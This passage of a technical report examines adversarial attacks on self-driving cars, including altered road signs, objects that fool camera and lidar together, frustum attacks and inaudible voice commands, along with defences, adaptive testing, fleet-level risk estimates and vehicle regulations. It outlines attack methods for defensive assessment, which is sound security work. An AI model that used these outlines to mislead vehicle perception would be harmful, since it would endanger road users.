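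A car could also delete a stored sign if the camera has a clear view of where the sign should be and no longer detects it. This would remove many false signs, but a patch that hides a real sign only at close range could then make the car delete it.

A map adds evidence that a sticker can't change. If the map gives a limit of 35 mph, the software can reject the 85 mph reading that McAfee's tape produced. Suppose the map contains 98% of signs and a pattern hides a sign from the cameras in 80% of passes. If the attacker picks a sign at random, both sources miss it in 1.6% of passes (0.02 × 0.8). If the attacker picks a temporary roadworks sign that isn't on the map, both miss it in 80% of passes.

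Maps go out of date, so a car that always follows its map will miss a new speed limit. But the map offers no protection against false signs if the camera always overrides it. If cars update the map with their own detections, one false sign could also reach the whole fleet. No published experiment appears to measure how well a sign map protects a production car from attacks, so a carmaker has to run its own tests with the map correct, outdated and switched off.

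### Agreement between sensors

Combining sensors protects a car only if an attack misleads one sensor and leaves another unaffected. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) was the first study of an attack on a camera and lidar at once. The attack uses a solid object whose shape is designed to mislead both. The shape determines where the lidar's laser pulses hit and changes the outline and shading in the camera image.

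Designing such an object is harder than designing a sticker. An attacker searches for a pattern by calculating how small changes affect the output, but the steps that turn a shape into lidar points and then into grid cells don't provide a usable gradient. Cao and colleagues built a method to work around this, then 3D-printed the object and recorded it with a real camera and lidar. They report that the attack works from different positions and transfers between fusion algorithms. Their results disprove the assumption that an attacker can't reach both sensors, but the recordings are not a test of a production car in traffic.

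The clothing that fooled combined visible and thermal detectors exposes the same weakness. In both cases, the sensors may all indicate an empty road, so a warning triggered by conflicting readings would not sound.

False lidar signals can also exploit a camera's inability to measure distance. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues tested on five camera-lidar models with three types of fusion. A frustum is the cone-like space behind a box in the camera image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box 90 pixels wide fits a 1.8-metre-wide car at 20 metres or a 2.5-metre-wide lorry at about 28 metres. False lidar points anywhere along this space can therefore be consistent with the image.

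When the sensors disagree, the car needs a rule for deciding whether to brake. Braking hard whenever either sensor detects an obstacle makes it more difficult for an attacker to hide an obstacle, but lets the attacker stop the car by fooling one sensor. Waiting until both sensors detect an obstacle makes false stops more difficult to cause, but lets an attacker hide a real obstacle by fooling one sensor.

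A third option is to slow down gently while collecting more evidence. Suppose that at 50 km/h the camera detects a pedestrian 32 metres ahead and the lidar does not. After one second of gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car has covered about 12 metres and slowed to 39 km/h. The pedestrian would then be 20 metres away, and the car could stop in about 7 metres by braking hard. During that second, a camera running at 30 frames a second would have taken 30 more frames. On a motorway, even gentle braking could surprise the driver behind, so testers should count needless slowdowns in ordinary traffic as well as missed obstacles.

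### Defences against false voice commands

The best place to filter out ultrasound is in front of the microphone's sensing parts, before the microphone converts it into speech. This requires a new microphone design, which existing cars can't get through a software update.

Software can instead look for the distortion that the conversion leaves behind, the ½m² term in the earlier calculation. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate recordings of real speech from recovered ultrasonic commands, and it classified all 14 test recordings correctly. Only seven of these were attacks, so the true miss rate could still be as high as 35%. The natural adaptive test would be to reshape the attack signal to reduce the distortion.

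For playback through loudspeakers, the most relevant experiment is a prototype that Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *SIEVE*, tested in a Toyota Camry. It checks each command in three steps:

- **Several loudspeakers or one source?** The same sound from several loudspeakers reaches the microphone at slightly different times. The software compares the recording with delayed copies of itself to find these repeats.
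- **Loudspeaker or person?** Small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies weakly, so the software measures how much of the sound's power lies below 2 kilohertz.
- **Driver or passenger?** Two microphones 5 centimetres apart point so that the driver's voice reaches both at the same time. Sound from other seats arrives at one of them up to 0.14 milliseconds earlier.

The designers also considered an attacker who boosts the low frequencies to get past the second step. The boost leaves tiny ripples in the sound wave, so they added a check that counts the wave's peaks and troughs. It identified 99.62% of recordings correctly. They claim an attacker can't pass both checks at once, but their evidence covers only this boost. An attacker with a better loudspeaker, or one who also corrects the timing of the frequencies, might leave fewer ripples.

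Noise affected the steps differently:

| Check | Engine idling | Streets, 20 mph | Highway, 50 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several loudspeakers, all tests | 83.3% | 73.8% | 71.4% |
| Single source recognised as single | 100% | 83.3% | 58.3% |
| Person or loudspeaker | 97.46% | 96.75% | 94.20% |

The third step identified the speaker correctly in 96.76% of sound segments overall and rejected the driver in 4.44%. The low figure for single sources is the most serious weakness, because a driver is a single source too. If these rates held for a driver's commands and the errors were independent, only about 52% of genuine commands on the highway would pass all three steps (0.583 × 0.942 × 0.956). This estimate is rough because the 58.3% represents 7 of 12 samples, and those came from a loudspeaker. SIEVE also rejects passengers by design, so they could no longer open their windows by voice. The checks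 took 214 milliseconds on a laptop, which is short enough for most cabin commands.

Wang and colleagues discuss hidden and inaudible commands as threats, but tested ordinary and frequency-corrected playback. A song with a hidden command should fail the first step if all four of the car's loudspeakers play it, since the prototype recognised four loudspeakers in every test. If one phone played the same song, it would have to fail the second step to be rejected.

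Asking for confirmation protects against all these attacks if the answer can't come from the same source as the command. If a hidden command and a hidden "yes" each work 10% of the time, both succeed in about 1% of plays. Repeating the "yes" ten times raises this to about 6.5%, assuming independent attempts. Requiring a button press blocks attacks that use only sound. The driver has to glance away or take a hand off the wheel to press it, so carmakers should reserve it for commands such as unlocking the doors.

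### Designing an adaptive test

The tester should give the attacker full access to the defended system, including its thresholds. If the defence removes patches, the attacker's search must reward patterns that both escape removal and fool the detector. If the defence makes random choices, the search should average over them. If it contains a step without a usable gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation or search by querying the system, as the thermal patch designers did.

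The attack also needs checking, because a weak attack makes any defence look good. More search steps should not lower its success rate, and a patch that covers the whole sign should hide it almost every time. If the attack fails these checks, a low success rate probably reflects a fault in the attack.

Redesigning the attack can change a result a lot even when the defence doesn't fail completely. When Chen's team redesigned AudioHijack, the share of altered recordings that the attention monitor missed more than quadrupled. Certified defences don't need this test for the patches they cover, but testers should still attack these defences with larger patches, several patches and false objects.

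### Which defences production cars use

Carmakers publish little about their defences, and most of the known measures have purposes other than stopping attacks:

| Measure | Known use |
|---|---|
| Sign memory | Some of the 2023 and 2024 cars in the display tests, but not all |
| Sign map | Zoox robotaxis |
| Several types of sensor | Common in automated driving systems, according to Cao and colleagues |
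| PIN for remote voice commands | Ford's link to Google Assistant, as tested before 2020 |
| Adversarial training | No public confirmation found |
| PatchCleanser, ObjectSeeker | No public confirmation found |
| SIEVE | Research prototype only |

Carmakers rarely disclose how they train their models, so the lack of confirmation that they use adversarial training is weak evidence that they don't. PatchCleanser and ObjectSeeker are less likely to be in use because they run the model many times on each frame.

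## Deciding whether the system is fit for the road

A test drive shows how one car responds to one altered sign, but an approval covers every car of that type on every road it may use. The assessor therefore first has to use the attack's success rate to estimate how many errors would occur across the fleet.

### From a success rate to errors per day

Suppose that somebody alters a stop sign at a busy junction. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each day 5,000 cars pass the sign, and 4% of them run the perception model that the pattern can fool. The attack succeeds in half of their passes, which here means that the car would fail to stop. Supervising drivers correct 95% of these errors:

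5,000 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 5 uncorrected errors a day

Without drivers, the last factor disappears and the figure is 100. One driverless car therefore adds as much risk at this sign as 20 supervised ones, and ten robotaxis a day would cause five uncorrected errors.

Most missed stops don't end in a crash, because the junction is often empty. If one uncorrected error in 1,000 leads to a crash, there is a crash every 200 days with drivers and every ten days without them.

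The success rate has to be the system-level rate per drive. The RP2 recordings discussed earlier gave 57%, 20% or 4%, depending on the metric and the assumed memorisation time. With 200 vulnerable cars a day, those rates give 114, 40 or 8 errors a day before any driver steps in.

The share of errors that drivers correct matters just as much, since a drop from 95% to 90% doubles the number left uncorrected. Drivers may notice that the car isn't slowing for a stop sign, but they are less likely to question a wrong speed limit if the alteration is as easy to overlook as McAfee's strip of tape. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance that steers and brakes under supervision, leaves responsibility with the driver, according to the text on EUR-Lex, but being responsible doesn't help a driver notice an error sooner.

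### What shared models and slow updates do to the figure

If a supplier sells the same model to several carmakers and 40% of the passing cars run it, there would be 50 uncorrected errors a day in the example with drivers and 1,000 without them. The same pattern may work at other junctions. Human drivers make mistakes too, but one sticker is unlikely to make thousands of them misread the same sign.

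The total also depends on how long the weakness lasts. Suppose the carmaker needs ten days to find the cause and write a fix, which then reaches the cars at a steady rate over 20 days. The driverless cars make 100 × 10 = 1,000 errors before the rollout and 100 × 20 / 2 = 1,000 during it, for a total of 2,000. With supervising drivers, the total is 100. Taking down the altered sign ends the errors at that junction at once, but leaves the cars vulnerable to any copy of it. A robotaxi company can also withdraw its cars within hours, while a carmaker can't easily stop people from using cars they have bought.

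Test drives alone can't prove that the daily number of errors is low. If 200 driverless cars each pass an altered sign once a day, they will average fewer than one error a day only if the attack succeeds on less than 0.5% of passes. Showing that at the usual 95% confidence level takes 598 passes without a successful attack (0.995⁵⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05), and that covers only one combination of sign, pattern and speed. Most of the evidence has to come from simulations and recordings, and monitoring after launch has to check it.

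### What UN Regulation 155 requires

None of the main approval rules sets a limit on the number of such errors. The most important rule on attacks is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In countries that apply it, a vehicle model must meet cybersecurity requirements to get type approval, the official permission to sell it.

A carmaker first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system. For each vehicle type it must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, put proportionate protections in place and test whether they work. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the high risks. After approval, the carmaker must monitor attacks continually and report to the authority at least once a year.

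Annex 5 of the regulation lists the threats that every assessment must cover. Manipulated signs, clothing and sounds are not among them. Two entries come close:

- "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" could cover a laser aimed at a camera, or ultrasound if a microphone counts as a sensor.
- Manipulation of the information that a sensor collects could cover a film over a lens. The annex gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

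The protections listed for these entries are access controls, which do not protect against a sticker on a traffic sign. But if a listed protection is irrelevant or insufficient, the carmaker must find another.

A patterned coat or a printed sign fits neither entry well, but the regulation implicitly covers such attacks. The assessment must also consider "any other relevant risk", including interactions with external systems. In 2022 a workshop for the countries involved concluded that Annex 5 should not become a checklist, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), a page on a website that collects vehicle regulation documents. A carmaker might argue that these objects fall outside the regulation because it defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components" and they don't touch any component. That argument is weak, because the objects are meant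 to make an electronic component give a wrong output. A carmaker that leaves these attacks out of its assessment should at least explain why.

The annex may change, though apparently not in this respect. The amendments that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists up to May 2026 cover matters such as converted vehicles and add-on equipment. One British proposal concerns companies that operate automated vehicles, because an attacker who breaks into their computers could send the vehicles unauthorised requests.

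### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two parallel texts: Global Technical Regulation 26, a template that countries write into their own law, and UN Regulation 185, which provides for type approvals that participating countries mutually recognise. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

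Both texts require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The rules therefore don't include a standard altered sign that every car must read correctly. At most, they imply that a good safety case would cover manipulated objects.

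An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls this a general concept and lets carmakers choose how to apply it. Their choice could determine how much an attack counts against the system. Most people can read a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that misses the sign does worse than a careful driver in that situation, but the carmaker could argue that its cars still crash less often overall. The comparison is less demanding for heat-masking clothing, because human drivers don't have thermal vision.

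The draft guidance explains the rules with examples but adds no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Even if the final version gave an altered sign as an example, that alone would not oblige carmakers to test one.

The guidance on what carmakers must report is also still changing. GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal to replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" (an ECU is an electronic control unit) with wording that covers any cybersecurity threat to such a unit. A sticker that causes a car to misread a sign doesn't compromise a control unit, because the computer still works as designed. Carmakers would have more reason to report such an attack under the broader wording.

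### The European Union, the United States and China

Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains the clearest legal reference to adversarial examples. It requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to alter their output, and specifically mentions inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. But Article 2 exempts vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 15. The European Commission must instead take these requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

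The Commission could add the AI Act's requirements to the EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, which was adopted in 2022, before the AI Act. EUR-Lex shows that this regulation was made under Article 11(2) of the EU's general vehicle safety regulation, and the AI Act's instruction to the Commission applies to rules made under that article. Until the Commission acts, Article 15 of the AI Act does not directly require a carmaker to test its sign recognition.

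In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve models in advance, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. Its voluntary cybersecurity guidance from 2022 is the only one of these official texts to mention altered road signs, which it includes in a list of sensor manipulations for carmakers to consider.

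The new UN rules don't automatically change American practice. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), each country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to start incorporating all or part of the regulation, or to explain in writing why it can't. NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving, and the possible chapters listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include safety cases, roadworks and driverless deployment, but not cybersecurity.

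China's mandatory standard GB 44495 has applied to newly approved models since January 2026. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system and a risk assessment, but it adds specific technical requirements and tests for external connections, communications, software updates and data. These tests don't cover manipulated signs, clothing or sounds, so only the general risk assessment could cover them. China is also preparing national rules on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' page on the draft guidance, China's representative said these rules build on the draft UN text and add more detailed provisions.

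| Rule | Force in October 2026 | Signs | Clothing | Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where countries apply it | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| UN rules on automated driving | Template adopted, Regulation 185 pending | Implied at most | Implied at most | Implied at most |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Reaches vehicles only through future rules | Implied | Implied | Implied |
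| NHTSA's 2022 guidance | Voluntary | Named | Absent | Implied, as sensor manipulation |
| China's GB 44495 | Binding for new models | Absent from the tests | Absent from the tests | Absent from the tests |

### Between the safety team and the security team

Industry standards explain how to do the work these rules require. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, for example when the camera works but the detector misses a sign against low sun. The standard calls the low sun a triggering condition and the detector's weakness a functional insufficiency. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the carmaker knows about them. Testing should reveal the unknown hazardous situations, and design changes should then make those situations less dangerous.

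ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, takes a similar approach to trained models. It traces wrong outputs to causes such as gaps in the training data, and covers data collection, the safety argument and monitoring after release. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, sets out what a safety case must address, including failures of perception and machine learning. It requires a security plan but leaves the methods to other standards.

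Deliberate attacks can be overlooked because these documents treat safety and security separately. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. But a security team used to looking for weaknesses in networks and software may regard a sticker on a traffic sign as a perception problem rather than a security one. Similarly, a coat that hides a pedestrian from a thermal camera causes the same detection failure whatever the wearer's intent, but it counts as a security matter only if the wearer means to avoid detection, and otherwise as a safety matter.

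The simplest remedy is for both teams to use a single list of perception failures. The safety team estimates how often each failure occurs by accident, the security team estimates how easily someone could cause it, and both use the same measurement of how the car responds. UNECE Regulation 155 offers some support for this approach. Its footnote on the knowledge that approval staff need gives an early version of the safety standard ISO 21448 as an example, alongside the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

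### Should these attacks hold back deployment?

Evidence from production cars supports going ahead. In the largest test of hiding attacks, 28 of 30 combinations failed in every run, and no published investigation has traced a crash on a public road to an adversarial example. Cars also miss unaltered signs. Suppose that a million cars each pass 20 stop signs a day and miss one unaltered sign in 10,000. They would miss 2,000 signs a day, and the altered sign in the driverless example would add only 5%. If automated cars crash less often than human drivers, delaying them for months to address a rare attack could cause more deaths than it prevents.

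To support this position, a carmaker needs evidence that attacks on its own car failed even when the attackers knew the perception model and adapted their patterns to it. It also needs crash rates for human drivers on the same roads, and logs that would reveal an attack, because without them a lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none happened.

The case for holding back is that the cars in the fleet share a model, so a better attack would raise the risk in all of them at once. Missed signs may not be spread evenly, as a daily average implies, because an attacker can pick a junction where drivers on the main road have no time to react. The two combinations that worked in the production test did so every time, on a car that anyone could buy. The published attacks that failed came from researchers without access to the carmaker's model, and a leaked model or a better surrogate could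 quickly change those results.

Supporters of this position still have to show that an attack changes how a current vehicle drives, not just what its detector outputs. They also have to show that the pattern still works after software updates and that other sensors or the map don't correct the error. Their case would be stronger if they could identify a plausible attacker, since knocking the sign down is easier. No one appears to have demonstrated such an attack on a driverless car in commercial service.

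Regulation 155 settles part of the dispute. It requires only proportionate protections, so a carmaker can use a modest one if attacks are rare, but it can't leave a relevant risk out of the assessment. Beyond that, the answer should depend on what the system does. For a sign icon on a dashboard, the first position is convincing, since a driver can read the sign and the car takes no action. For a driverless car that relies on its cameras to detect stop signs, the second is stronger, because nobody in the car can correct the error and the carmaker can run the missing test at modest cost. These are reasons to require the test, but they don't show that the car would fail it.

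This judgement is still needed under the new UN rules. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but said they should not count as "definitive validation" of the technology.

### The decisions open to an assessor

**Restricting the function** works when the harm depends on one step in the sequence of events. A car can display a speed limit without letting the cruise control adopt it, and a voice assistant can play music without being able to unlock the doors. A robotaxi company can keep its cars away from roadworks until they handle temporary signs reliably. The assessor should repeat the successful attack after the change to confirm that the restriction prevents the harm.

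**The system should have a second source of data.** Regulation 155 mentions comparing data from different sources as a possible protection against manipulated sensor data. A map could be the second source for stop signs, but the example still gives 100 errors a day at a sign missing from the map. The carmaker should therefore identify these signs and decide how the car will approach them. If the second source is another sensor, the test must include an attack on both sensors.

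If the expected harm before a fix is small, the assessor can approve a system with a known weakness for a limited time, while the carmaker monitors its cars and prepares a patch. Attacks are hard to notice, because a car that misses a sign has no detection to record. The carmaker can instead compare cars with each other. If cars that used to stop at a junction begin to drive through it, someone should inspect the sign.

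General safety indicators may miss a car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction, because it keeps a normal distance from other road users. GlobalAutoRegs' 2026 list of documents on automated driving includes research that the European Commission presented in October 2026 on two such indicators, the distance and the time to collision between vehicles. They separated crashes from normal driving with scores of 0.883 and 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

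The approval should set a deadline for the fix and name the person who can suspend the service. Under Regulation 155, the carmaker must notify the authority of changes that affect cybersecurity, and the authority may require further tests. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how carmakers manage their AI models, so that each model update would not need a new approval. That could speed up repairs, but the carmaker would still have to rerun the old attacks on every new version. In May 2026, Germany asked what happens to post-approval safety duties if the manufacturer no longer exists.

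Under Regulation 155, the authority must refuse approval if the carmaker has not assessed the risks exhaustively, protected the vehicle proportionately, tested the protections sufficiently or supplied enough information. It can therefore refuse because evidence is missing, as well as because the vehicle failed a test. If a camera-only robotaxi repeatedly runs an altered stop sign, and the company can neither add a second source of information nor avoid the affected roads, a promise to patch the system later is not enough for approval. In the United States, no federal authority makes this decision before launch, so the carmaker's own assessor has to be able to stop the release.
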